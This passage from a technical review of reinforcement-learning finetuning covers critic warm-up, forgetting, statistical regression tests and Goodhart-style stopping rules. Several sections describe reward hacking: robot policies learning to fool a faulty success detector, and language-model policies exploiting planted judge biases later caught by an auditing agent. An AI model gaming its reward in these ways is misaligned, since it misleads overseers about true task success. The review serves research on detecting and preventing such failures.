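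The content of the warm-up data matters more than the amount. Filling the buffer with random actions before the first update helped little. Using 5,000 steps from the old recordings worked about as well on the robot-hand tasks but much worse in mazes, where a random sample included many places irrelevant to the current goal. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes made training unstable, and one of 20,000 steps slowed improvement in one kitchen task.

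WSRL reduces the damage, but its success rate still dipped after the warm-up before recovering faster than that of the other methods. Zhou and colleagues tried freezing the policy for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic trained, but the success rate still fell once they unfroze the policy. They argue that no method can rule out an initial drop on every task, because a tiny change in an action may be enough to miss a reward.

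They also measured how far the policy and the critic moved during the first 50,000 steps on six tasks. They used KL divergence from the pretrained policy for the policy, and for the critic they converted the values of several actions into probabilities and compared those. On newly visited states, WSRL's policy stayed close to the original, while the policies trained with CQL and the calibrated method moved much further. WSRL's critic also stayed fairly stable, but the other two critics usually diverged.

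On the old recorded states, all three policies moved away from the original. Zhou and colleagues interpret WSRL's shift as dropping behaviour that the current task doesn't need, such as routes to other parts of a maze. The quick recovery supports this interpretation, but KL divergence alone doesn't show whether the lost behaviour was useless or a skill the policy will need later. The dip also shows that success can fall while the policy's KL divergence on the states it visits is small.

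### Whether to pretrain the critic at all

Developers could try to avoid the problems an old critic causes by starting with a new one. Most robot policies learn by imitation and have no critic, so their developers can choose whether to pretrain one before finetuning. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compares a Q-function pretrained on the recordings with a randomly initialized one, each paired with the same imitation-trained policy. The comparison used a correct reward and covered six simulated manipulation tasks, with three random seeds each.

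Pretraining the Q-function brought little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Any early lead it gave disappeared as finetuning continued. The result held when the critic was updated 20 times as often, and with a second algorithm.

Dong and colleagues explain this as a mismatch of targets. A pretrained Q-function estimates what an action is worth if the *initial* policy takes over afterwards, but finetuning requires an estimate of its worth if a better policy takes over. To test this, they trained an initial policy to nearly 100% success and compared its Q-function with those of policies that reinforcement learning had also brought to about 100%. The two kinds of Q-function still ranked actions somewhat differently. Three ways of optimizing the policy against the Q-function before online training did not close the gap.

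The main algorithm, EXPO, probably keeps a random critic from wrecking a good policy, even though the critic ranks actions arbitrarily at first. EXPO continues to train the base policy by imitation. To choose an action, it samples several from that policy, adds slightly edited versions, and executes the one the critic rates highest, so even a useless critic can only pick actions close to those the base policy would take. Half of each training batch also came from the recordings. A random critic might do much more damage with an algorithm that lets it change the policy freely.

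The study therefore qualifies the earlier advice. *Cal-QL* recommends carrying a calibrated critic into finetuning, and WSRL starts from both the old policy and the old critic. Zhou and colleagues had already found that the old critic helped mainly in mazes with broad recordings. For an imitation policy with narrow, successful demonstrations, the new results suggest that pretraining a critic is not worth much effort. Dong and colleagues did not test conservative critics, so a developer who reuses one still needs to correct its scale. The study also compared two finetuning methods with each other and did not examine how often either leaves a policy worse than it was before finetuning.

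Their own proposal extends the warm-up phase by training several extra policies on the same demonstrations, running all of them, and giving the critic the combined experience. A single policy tends to repeat nearly the same action in a given state, so the critic learns little about the alternatives. The extra policies improved finetuning performance by an average factor of 1.26 over ordinary critic pretraining. With the total number of attempts held fixed, performance generally rose with the number of policies, up to five, the most they tried.

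### A language model with a badly initialized critic

A faulty critic can also harm language models. Yuan and colleagues used a few dozen examples to teach Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length before answering. A fixed rule then compared each final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or −1. They used no KL penalty because this reward left little to exploit.

Using a copy of the reward model as the critic in PPO shortened the answers, and accuracy on the AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, ended at 5.6%. Yuan and colleagues state that PPO failed to improve on the initial model, so the initial model scored at least 5.6%.

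The critic here estimates the value of an unfinished answer, and PPO combines its estimates into an advantage for each token:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\left[r_{t+l}+V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\right]$$

Each bracket contains any reward received at that token plus the change in the critic's forecast. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to later changes. Because the copied reward model undervalued unfinished answers, its forecasts rose as the answer grew, whether or not the reasoning was good. These rises added up to undeserved positive advantages, largest for the earliest tokens.

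The first of two repairs was to pretrain the critic on the frozen policy's answers, which worked better with 100 steps than with 50 or 150. The second was to use separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. PPO usually sets both to 0.95, so only 0.6% of the final reward directly reaches a token 100 places earlier, and these answers run to thousands of tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic removes this decay, while a value slightly below 1 for the policy keeps its updates less noisy.

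| Training method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| PPO with both repairs | 41.9% |
| GRPO (no critic) | 35.8% |

The contribution of each repair is less certain than it appears in the table. The run with only a pretrained critic has the same AIME and science-question scores as a run that set $\lambda$ to 1 for both policy and critic, so part of the rise from 5.6% to 29.4% may come from $\lambda$. The overall conclusion is more certain because the reward was the same in every run. A sound critic was also better than none. When the model could write answers twice as long, PPO with both repairs reached 48.8%, while GRPO, which has no critic, reached 38.9%.

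Yuan and colleagues conclude that matching the critic to the policy matters more when the initial policy is stronger, because a mismatched critic can quickly destroy a carefully trained pattern of reasoning. Training the critic first stopped the collapse in answer length but did not prevent WSRL's dip. One likely reason is that PPO's critic only helps to judge tokens the model has written, while WSRL's policy moves towards the actions its Q-function rates highest, including ones it has rarely tried.

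### How a false success spreads through the critic

With a learned reward, the critic can do harm without making any error of its own. Suppose a detector wrongly gives a reward of 1 for a cup held in front of the shelf. A state from which the policy reliably reaches that position 20 steps later gains

$$0.99^{20}\approx0.82$$

in value at a discount of 0.99. The critic is correctly predicting the reward that the detector will give. Its estimate is too high only as a forecast of true success.

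One scoring mistake can therefore draw the policy toward it from many steps away. For example, the arm may be 20 steps from placing the cup, which works 80% of the time, and also 20 steps from a position that always fools the detector. After discounting, trying to place the cup is worth $0.8\times0.82\approx0.65$ and fooling the detector is worth 0.82, so the critic assigns a higher value to the wrong move long before the detector makes its mistake. A policy gradient method without a critic would also reinforce that move, but only through complete attempts that ended in a false success. A critic can apply the higher value to other attempts that share part of the route.

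Random false positives may also do more harm when a critic learns from them. Without a critic, they mostly slow learning, as the theory of faulty checkers predicts. Suppose a detector passes 10% of failures at random, and the robot has tried each of ten useless actions nine times. The average pass rate is 10%, but the highest of the ten observed rates will be about 27% on average. A critic that takes the maximum will then value the state at about 0.27 when its true value is zero, and bootstrapping will spread this overestimate to earlier states.

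*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the Atari game Alien to describe another way one reward can spread. When an action earns a positive reward, the network also raises that action's value in similar states. The maximum over actions in the next state then tends to select the same action, which raises the first estimate again. Rewards of zero don't start this loop. The rewards in Alien were correct, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that, so a false positive should also start the loop, while a false negative that gives zero should not.

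Huang and colleagues support part of this argument with a proof. They treat a vision-language reward as an estimate of a state's value, and show that rewarding an unsatisfied instruction makes the estimate exceed the best value achievable from that state. The proof does not show that a competent policy will lose its skill.

There is little direct evidence for the combined effect. In the closest experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a robot arm to move a bowl, and the arm improved even though most of the successes RoboReward reported were false. Their steering policy learned through a critic that they updated four times for every policy update. The critic may have spread the false successes to earlier steps, but they did not report its estimates along the way or repeat the run with a different critic.

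Other results show that the two faults need not occur together. The noise selectors that Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer's scores regressed without any critic, so a faulty reward alone can cause regression. A learned reward and a critic can also work well together. Zhou and colleagues tested WSRL on a physical arm that inserts a block with pegs into matching holes, using a success classifier trained on 200 positive and 500 negative examples. The arm improved from 13 successes in 20 trials to 20 in 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. They did not count the classifier's false positives, so the critic may have had few to spread.

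Measuring the interaction would take four finetuning runs from the same competent policy, one for each combination of reward (correct or learned) and critic (repaired or unrepaired). If the two faults amplify each other, the run with both should lose more capability than the two single-fault runs combined. Recording the critic's estimates during episodes that end in a known false success would show whether the estimates rise at earlier steps before the policy changes its behavior. None of these studies ran all four combinations, so the claim that a critic makes false positives worse for a competent policy rests on the arithmetic and on experiments that tested each fault separately.

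## Experiments on forgetting during finetuning

Because a policy uses the same parameters in every situation, an update that improves one behaviour can damage others, even with a correct reward and an accurate critic. Later updates repair the damage if the policy keeps using those other behaviours during training, but otherwise the damage builds up.

### How learning one skill erases another

Wołczyk and colleagues demonstrate this with a task small enough to work through by hand. An agent walks along a line from its home to an apple, then walks back. Each step in the right direction earns 1 point, and each step in the wrong direction loses 1. The agent observes only a number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. It steps right with probability

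$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wo+b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are its only parameters. A gradient step changes $w$ in proportion to the observation. When the agent learns to step right on the way out, $b$ therefore rises by some amount $h$ and $w$ changes by $-ch$. The sum $wo+b$ rises by $h(1+c^2)$ on the way out. It also rises by $h(1-c^2)$ on the way back, which does harm if $c$ is less than 1, because the agent should be stepping left there.

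Suppose $c=0.5$ and both of the agent's parameters start at zero. The agent practises only the way back until it steps left 98% of the time, then only the way out until it steps right 98% of the time. On the way back, it now steps left only 54% of the time, although no reward ever favoured the wrong direction. With $c=1$, the two skills would not interfere.

How much an agent forgets depends on how often it practices the old skill during finetuning, as well as on how much the skills overlap. Wołczyk and colleagues finetuned agents that already knew the way home from an apple. The agents forgot more when the apple was farther from home, because they reached it less often early in finetuning and so had less practice at returning.

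### Two ways to stop practising a skill

Wołczyk and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a policy stops practising something it can already do. In the first, a *state coverage gap*, the initial policy can handle the later part of a task but has never learned the earlier part, like the robot that could move objects but not open the drawer that held them.

In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the initial policy imitates an expert and behaves reasonably well everywhere, but its small mistakes add up. If it makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it survives 100 steps about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Finetuning therefore trains it mostly on early situations, even though it can also handle later ones.

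Only the imperfect cloning gap can easily produce a regression on the whole task. A policy with a state coverage gap fails the whole task from the start, so its overall success cannot fall. It can still lose valuable skill at the later stage, but only a separate test of that stage shows the loss.

### Penalties that retain old skills

Wołczyk and colleagues tested several ways to prevent forgetting, three of which add a penalty to the reinforcement-learning loss. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps important parameters near their initial values:

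$$\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here $\theta_{0,i}$ is a parameter's value in the initial policy and $\theta_i$ is its current value. The weight $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information matrix and is large when a small change in that parameter would strongly affect the policy's choices on the old data.

Behaviour-cloning replay constrains what the policy does instead of its parameters. Before finetuning, the developers store a set $\mathcal{B}$ of situations from the initial policy's training. The penalty is

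$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\right]$$

Kickstarting uses the same divergence but averages it over situations that the current policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\right]$$

Kickstarting suits an imperfect cloning gap, where the initial policy behaves sensibly in the situations it meets. It fails completely in a state coverage gap, because it trains the policy to keep its initial behavior in early situations that the policy never learned to handle. Replay suits a state coverage gap because the stored situations all come from the later part of the task, so the policy is free to change its behavior in the earlier part. In an imperfect cloning gap, the stored situations can include early ones, so replay can also preserve the mistakes that keep the policy from getting further.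 EWC needs no stored situations during finetuning, but it restricts changes to important parameters even when the new skill requires those changes.

The usual KL penalty in language-model training closely resembles kickstarting, but with the two distributions swapped. It compares the trained and original policies only in situations the trained policy encounters, so it cannot directly protect a skill that the trained policy has stopped using.

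### NetHack

The clearest regression in these experiments occurred in NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for each game. The initial policy learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps. It scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Wołczyk and colleagues finetuned it with a version of PPO, using increases in the game's score as the reward. The table shows averages over 1,000 games for each finished policy.

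| Training | Score | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | over 5,000 | mostly 1 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain finetuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Finetuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Finetuning with behaviour-cloning replay | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Finetuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain finetuning erased almost all the benefit of imitation and left the policy slightly worse than one trained from scratch. The policy trained with EWC also finished below its starting score. Kickstarting roughly doubled the score, so the initial policy had plenty of room to improve.

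An untrained critic probably doesn't explain the collapse, because Wołczyk and colleagues first trained the critic for 500 million game steps with the rest of the network frozen. They also tested the skill directly by starting policies from 200 saved games in which AutoAscend had just reached level 4. Performance from these starting points fell quickly under plain finetuning, but replay and kickstarting improved it.

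Forgetting the deeper levels probably does not explain the whole loss. The initial policy rarely reached those levels, so it must have earned many of its points on the first level. The finetuned policy probably also became worse at surviving on the first level, perhaps in situations that arise only late in a long game. The runs with a retention penalty also differed in leaving out the usual bonus for random behaviour. Kickstarting would limit damage from almost any cause, because it keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour.

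Replay and kickstarting differ more clearly on Sokoban, a puzzle level. Solving it brings no immediate points but unlocks equipment that helps much later. The plain policy forgot how to solve it. Kickstarting also preserved the skill poorly, because the policy did not reach the puzzle early in finetuning and so the penalty never applied there. Replay preserved the skill better because it kept training the policy on AutoAscend's recorded games, which included the puzzle.

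### Montezuma's Revenge and the four-stage robot task

Wołczyk and colleagues created a state coverage gap in Montezuma's Revenge by training a policy on the game from Room 7 onward, then finetuning it on the whole game from Room 1. Under plain finetuning, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the policy had learned to get back to Room 7, but did not return to its original level. With replay or EWC, success in Room 7 stayed close to its original level. The replay policy achieved the best overall score, and the EWC policy levelled off early at a lower score.

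In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and then push another object around a wall. The initial policy had reached 100% success on the last two stages but had never practised the first two. Wołczyk and colleagues finetuned it with SAC on the full sequence, using at least 20 random seeds per method.

Plain finetuning did no better than training from scratch. While learning the first two stages, the policy forgot the last two and had to relearn them. With replay, it completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Keeping 10,000 old steps in SAC's training data also helped, but less than replay, and EWC came third.

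Measurements on the last stage show that a small change in the policy can ruin a skill. After 100,000 steps, the policy's success rate had dropped to zero, even though it still gave a high probability to the right actions in some situations. By 500,000 steps, it gave them a low probability everywhere. It later relearned the stage with a different solution.

The network had a separate output layer for each stage, and the arm could not practise the last stage until it had completed the others, so the damage must have come mainly through the layers the stages shared. Larger networks did not prevent the damage, and adding more unfamiliar stages at the start made it worse.

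### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised finetuning

Reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised finetuning in a different test, despite the forgetting seen in the robot and NetHack results. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot policy, to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task they compared supervised finetuning with GRPO, which used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty.

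The experiments measured forgetting as a decline on unrelated tasks, which were six general benchmarks for the language models and opening and closing drawers for the robot. Across dozens of training settings, reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no change on the old ones. Supervised finetuning achieved similar gains only with a loss of old skills, most severely in mathematics.

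The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the initial and finetuned policies, measured on the *new* task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both kinds of training in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71% in the language models. Parameter changes predicted forgetting much less well, explaining only 58% in the image experiment even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted them by Fisher information, as EWC does. This may be one reason EWC was the weakest penalty in NetHack.

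Reinforcement learning stays close to the initial policy because it trains on answers the policy already gives, while supervised finetuning can pull the policy towards answers it would never have given. Training the model only on its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so learning from failures does not explain GRPO's low forgetting.

For a pass/fail reward, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the nearest policy that always passes is the initial policy with its failed attempts filtered out. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is

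$$-\ln(\text{initial pass rate})$$

The nearest policy that always passes is 0.16 nats from an initial policy that passes 85% of the time and 1.9 nats from one that passes 15% of the time. If forgetting increases with this distance, a competent policy should forget less. But in the proof, passing means being accepted by the reward, so with a faulty success detector, the nearest policy that always passes still includes the initial policy's false positives.

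These findings are compatible with the collapse in NetHack. A language model can practise on every question from the first update, however badly it answers, but a NetHack policy can practise only in the situations it is skilled enough to reach. Its average KL divergence on the situations it visits may be small while its behaviour changes greatly in situations it no longer reaches. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not test algorithms such as SAC that reuse old experience, and their robot evidence comes from one short task.

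### Skills lost before reinforcement learning begins

Some losses seen after finetuning occurred during the earlier supervised training. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. They then tested whether the models could still play when those cards counted as 11, 12 and 13.

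Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in supervised training and then fell, while accuracy under the original rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost ability but rarely exceeded the early peak. It worked only when started from a middle range of supervised checkpoints, where the model solved roughly 40–80% of the original problems. The researchers attribute this to PPO, whose updates can become unstable when successes heavily outnumber failures or the reverse.

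A larger experiment with Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern. The model was trained first on worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table shows its scores on tests outside that training.

| Test | Best early checkpoint | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
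| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| Specialist knowledge (SuperGPQA) | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |

Reinforcement learning did not cause a regression here, since the average score rose by 3.5 points from its starting point. But the average hides the fact that instruction following barely recovered. The comparison also unfairly favors the early checkpoint, because Jin and colleagues selected it for its high scores on these tests.

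Robot policies can lose abilities during supervised training even when their average success rate doesn't fall. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) repeatedly ran simulated policies from the same starting positions. With more training, the policies became more reliable from easy positions but lost their occasional successes from hard ones. For example, if success rises from 50% to 65% at one position and falls from 10% to zero at another, the average rises from 30% to 32.5%, but the policy no longer has any successes at the hard position to learn from.

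When two checkpoints had similar average success, finetuning with reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from the earlier one, which still succeeded occasionally from more positions.

### What a biased reward adds

A biased reward can increase forgetting by moving the policy further from where it started, but it need not. In the simulated drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, policies trained on the learned reward and on the correct one ended at nearly the same KL divergence. If the pattern Shenfeld and colleagues found also held there, the two policies would have forgotten similar amounts about other tasks, even though one opened the wrong drawer much more often.

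*Checking the Checkers* summarizes work by Cai and colleagues, who found evidence that noisy rewards damage unrelated abilities. They trained language models with a checker that made random errors and errors related to the format of the answer. Without a correction for the noise, the models learned less and also lost general ability. According to the summary, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of difficult school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

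It is unclear whether this 30-point gap is a regression, because *Checking the Checkers* does not state whether 73.9 is the score before training or the score of a comparison run. The paper puts an arrow between the two figures, but it also puts one between the scores of two separate runs by Agrawal and colleagues.

Random noise could plausibly cause such a loss without favouring any particular behaviour. One inferred explanation is that wrong rewards still change the parameters, and training does not correct the damage to skills the model does not practise. Cai and colleagues' remedies focus on the training signal. One correction uses both error rates but becomes unstable when the checker is little better than chance. Another needs only the false-negative rate, which a small model estimates by rechecking about 10% of rejected answers. When false negatives depended on format, this correction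 raised performance from 20.4 to 31.2. *Checking the Checkers* does not report how much ARC-C ability either correction restored.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* describes a separate method for training on noisy answer labels that improved average scores on three benchmarks outside the training task, including ARC-C, by 3.3% to 4.6%. This supports a link between label noise and general ability, but the improvement is relative to another training method, so it does not show that either method avoids a regression.

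Models can also lose abilities within the training task even when average accuracy does not fall. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, also described in *Checking the Checkers*, language models earned rewards for agreeing with their own most common answer. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, yet accuracy per attempt stayed level or rose. The models could become more consistent on problems they usually got right while losing the rare correct answers to harder ones. The reward probably caused this loss, since it favours a wrong answer whenever most attempts agree on it, but average accuracy alone would hide the loss whatever its cause.

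### When a false success ends the attempt

On a robot, a false positive may cause forgetting by ending an attempt before the policy reaches the later stages. Suppose an arm completes the first stage of a task in 90 of 100 attempts, and the detector wrongly ends 10% of those 90 before the second stage. The arm then practises the second stage 81 times. If the false success earns a high reward, training makes it more common. Once the detector ends 80% of the attempts that complete the first stage, the arm practises the second stage only 18 times, while updates from the first stage keep changing the parameters that both stages share.

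This would give a competent policy something like an imperfect cloning gap. The apple experiment supports part of the argument, because agents forgot more when fewer of their attempts reached the second phase. But they reached it less often because of distance, not a faulty detector, so it is still an inference that false positives would lead to forgotten skills. Robot experiments in which false successes ended attempts early did not test the later skills separately.

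Two changes to such an experiment would separate forgetting from the direct effect of the reward. In one run, the detector would give its usual reward for a false success but let the attempt continue. In another, it would end the attempt without giving a reward. If the later skill deteriorated only when attempts ended early, lack of practice would be the likely cause. Researchers would need to test that skill by starting attempts at the later stage, since a policy that always stops early would fail the whole task even if it retained the skill.

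Replay should help in this case because it includes situations from the later stage even when the policy no longer reaches them. Kickstarting would protect that stage less and less as the policy stopped visiting it.

### The cost of retention

Retention penalties preserve the initial policy's faults along with its skills. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that these penalties can stop a poor policy from improving, and that it may be hard to identify which situations to protect. In their NetHack experiments, they gradually weakened the kickstarting penalty, halving it about every 35,000 training steps.

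The trade-off is easy to calculate for a single situation with two outcomes. Let $p_0$ be the initial chance of success and $p$ the chance after training. A correct reward gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence used in replay and kickstarting. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p-p_0=\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}$$

If the reward is reversed, giving 1 for failure and 0 for success, the left side becomes $p_0-p$. The table shows the results for a policy that starts at 80% success.

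| Penalty strength, $\beta$ | Success with a correct reward | Success with a backwards reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 78% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 35% |

Weakening the penalty from 2 to 0.5 adds 7 points if the reward is correct but subtracts 34 if it is backwards. A competent policy can improve only a little but could get much worse, so strong retention makes more sense for it than for a weak policy.

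The choice of which old attempts to replay matters as much as the strength of the penalty. If developers replay all of a competent robot's old attempts, they also replay the failures that the detector mistakes for successes. If the robot sometimes stops with a cup in front of the shelf, both the false reward and the penalty for changing would then reinforce that behaviour. Replaying only attempts that a person has confirmed as successful avoids this but requires more labelling.

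## Detecting a regression and deciding when to stop

Better rewards, warmed-up critics and retention losses all lower the risk of a regression, but none rules it out. Developers therefore have to measure true performance before and during finetuning.

### A monitoring procedure

1. Measure the initial policy's true success rate from a fixed set of starting conditions.
2. Audit the learned reward on those attempts. Sort the failures by type and compare each type's average score with that of the successes.
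3. At regular intervals during training, run the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from the same starting conditions. Judge it by a trusted outcome that plays no part in training.
4. Count each type of failure separately, and also count successes that do some other harm, such as opening a second drawer.
5. Keep the initial policy ready to restore, and decide in advance how large a fall will trigger a rollback.

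The audit in the second step supplies the data for the check that Luo and colleagues used before training to predict which failures would grow. The audit is slow because a competent policy seldom fails. If one attempt in 100 ends in a particular false positive, developers need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Starting some attempts from difficult positions produces failures faster, but the frequencies of those failures no longer match those in ordinary use.

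The trusted outcome might be a person's count of cups on the shelf, a simulator's record, or a set of program tests that training never uses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that any sound stopping rule needs such a protected source of evidence to catch overoptimization.

Checks also have to be frequent enough to catch an exploit soon after it appears. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two. An auditing agent flagged all six affected runs without seeing the judge.

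### What the training logs can miss

Training programs already record the learned reward, the KL divergence and the critic's values, so monitoring them takes almost no extra effort. But the learned reward may rise either because the policy is improving or because it is exploiting an error in the reward, and the KL divergence doesn't show whether the policy has changed for better or worse.

Critic values may jump because the critic is correcting estimates that were too low or because it has begun to overestimate. It is overestimating if it predicts more learned reward than the policy goes on to collect. If the policy collects a high learned reward in attempts that truly failed, the reward itself is wrong, though the critic may be predicting it perfectly.

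Average success is the most trustworthy of the common measures, but gains from some starting positions can hide a loss from another, so developers should also compare results for each starting position. The average also doesn't distinguish between types of failure, so the fourth step counts each type separately.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Small tests miss large regressions. Let $p_0$ be the initial policy's true success rate and $p_1$ the checkpoint's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each policy needs about

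$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

independent trials. The 5% level means that two equally good policies will appear to differ one time in 20. For a fall from 90% to 80%, which doubles the number of failures, the formula gives 196 trials per policy.

Robot papers often use 20 trials per policy. With that many, the same approximation gives only about a 14% chance of detecting that fall, and the checkpoint's success rate would have to drop to roughly 53% before the chance reached 80%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, at 95% confidence. It also warns that robot trials may not be independent, since they share an operator, a setup or a long continuous session, in which case the formula underestimates how many are needed.

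Developers can reduce the cost in several ways:

- A test that looks only for a fall, and ignores improvements, needs about 155 trials per policy instead of 196.
- The initial policy needs measuring only once. If developers give it 1,000 trials, each checkpoint needs about 135.
- Running both policies from the same starting positions removes some of the noise. If the checkpoint newly fails from 12% of positions and newly succeeds from 2%, about 108 matched pairs are enough.
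- A sequential test looks at the results as they arrive and stops once the answer is clear.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a sequential test for robot policies that ends early when two policies clearly differ and runs longer when they are close. The test starts from the assumption that the new policy is no better than the old one. Failing it doesn't show that the new policy is worse, so to detect a regression, developers need to swap the two policies and test whether the old one is better. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to more detailed measures than success or failure, which also reduces the number of trials needed.

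### Choosing a checkpoint without fooling oneself

Developers usually test several checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score, which makes it look better than it is. If ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 20 trials, the highest score will be about 93% on average. If the initial policy succeeded 90% of the time, its developers would conclude that finetuning had helped a little, although every checkpoint was 10 percentage points worse.

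This is the optimizer's curse again, with checkpoints in place of actions. Larger tests shrink the error but do not remove it. With 196 trials each, the best of the ten checkpoints would still show about 84%. The remedy is to choose a checkpoint with one set of trials and estimate its performance only from a fresh set.

### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this separation to provide a guarantee. The user picks a minimum acceptable performance, such as the initial policy's, and a tolerable error rate $\delta$, such as 5%. The algorithm either returns a new policy or reports that it found no solution, and the chance that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most $\delta$.

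The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded attempts into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to find one candidate policy and the test set to calculate a lower bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound falls below the minimum, the algorithm keeps the old policy.

The candidate does not have to run during the test. The algorithm estimates its performance from the old policy's attempts by giving each attempt the weight

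$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

which is large when the candidate $\pi$ would have been more likely than the old policy $\pi_0$ to take the recorded actions. This avoids testing a dangerous policy on real equipment or customers, but the weights become unstable over long attempts. If the candidate is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that single attempt gets a weight of about 13,800.

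Thomas and colleagues tested the bound on a standard simulated problem, driving a weak car out of a valley. With its strictest form, they needed data from 900 attempts to approve an improvement, or 400 with a more cautious search for candidates. With an approximate bound based on resampling the data, they needed as few as 50. They allowed an error rate of 5% and observed errors in fewer than 0.6% of cases in this problem and none in their other two, which included an advertising task based on real data.

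Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the paper's figure for the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over $k$ rounds, which can be as high as $k\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error rate allowed in each round. Testing ten checkpoints at 5% each could produce at least one wrong approval up to half the time. Testing each at 0.5% keeps the total chance to at most 5%.

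When developers can safely run the candidate, they can test it directly, without the weights, but strict tests reject many good policies. One way to show with 95% confidence that a checkpoint exceeds 90% success is for it to succeed in 29 out of 29 trials. A policy that had truly improved to 95% would pass this test only 23% of the time. At 99.5% confidence, the requirement rises to 51 out of 51. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that existing safety checks too often force a return to the old policy because they lack statistical power. Its method uses a more powerful test and allows for several candidates at once.

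Later work extended the approach to other requirements, such as limits on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to language models, again holding back data for a final safety test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such algorithms can certify the policies they produce but cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained.

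The guarantee applies only to the reward in the recordings. If that reward came from a success detector, the test certifies that the new policy will score at least as well on the detector as the old one did. An arm that has learned to stop with the cup in front of the shelf would pass easily if the detector counts that as a success. Protecting against a biased reward requires trusted labels for the test attempts.

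### A stopping rule from geometry

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ask whether developers can know when to stop training without measuring the true reward. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. This list is a point in a space with many dimensions. For a task with finitely many states and actions, the points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's total reward depends only on how far its point lies along that direction.

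Training moves the point in the direction of the learned reward. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, and the policy starts inside the solid, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point hits a face and slides along it in whichever direction still increases the learned reward, which may lower the true reward. The point changes direction again at each further face, and after each change the learned reward rises less per unit of distance.

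The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the learned and true rewards, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the learned reward and the policy's current path. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the learned one, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ from the path. It is still certain to rise as long as that sum is below 90°, or equivalently $\cos\varphi>\sin\theta$. Training should therefore stop when

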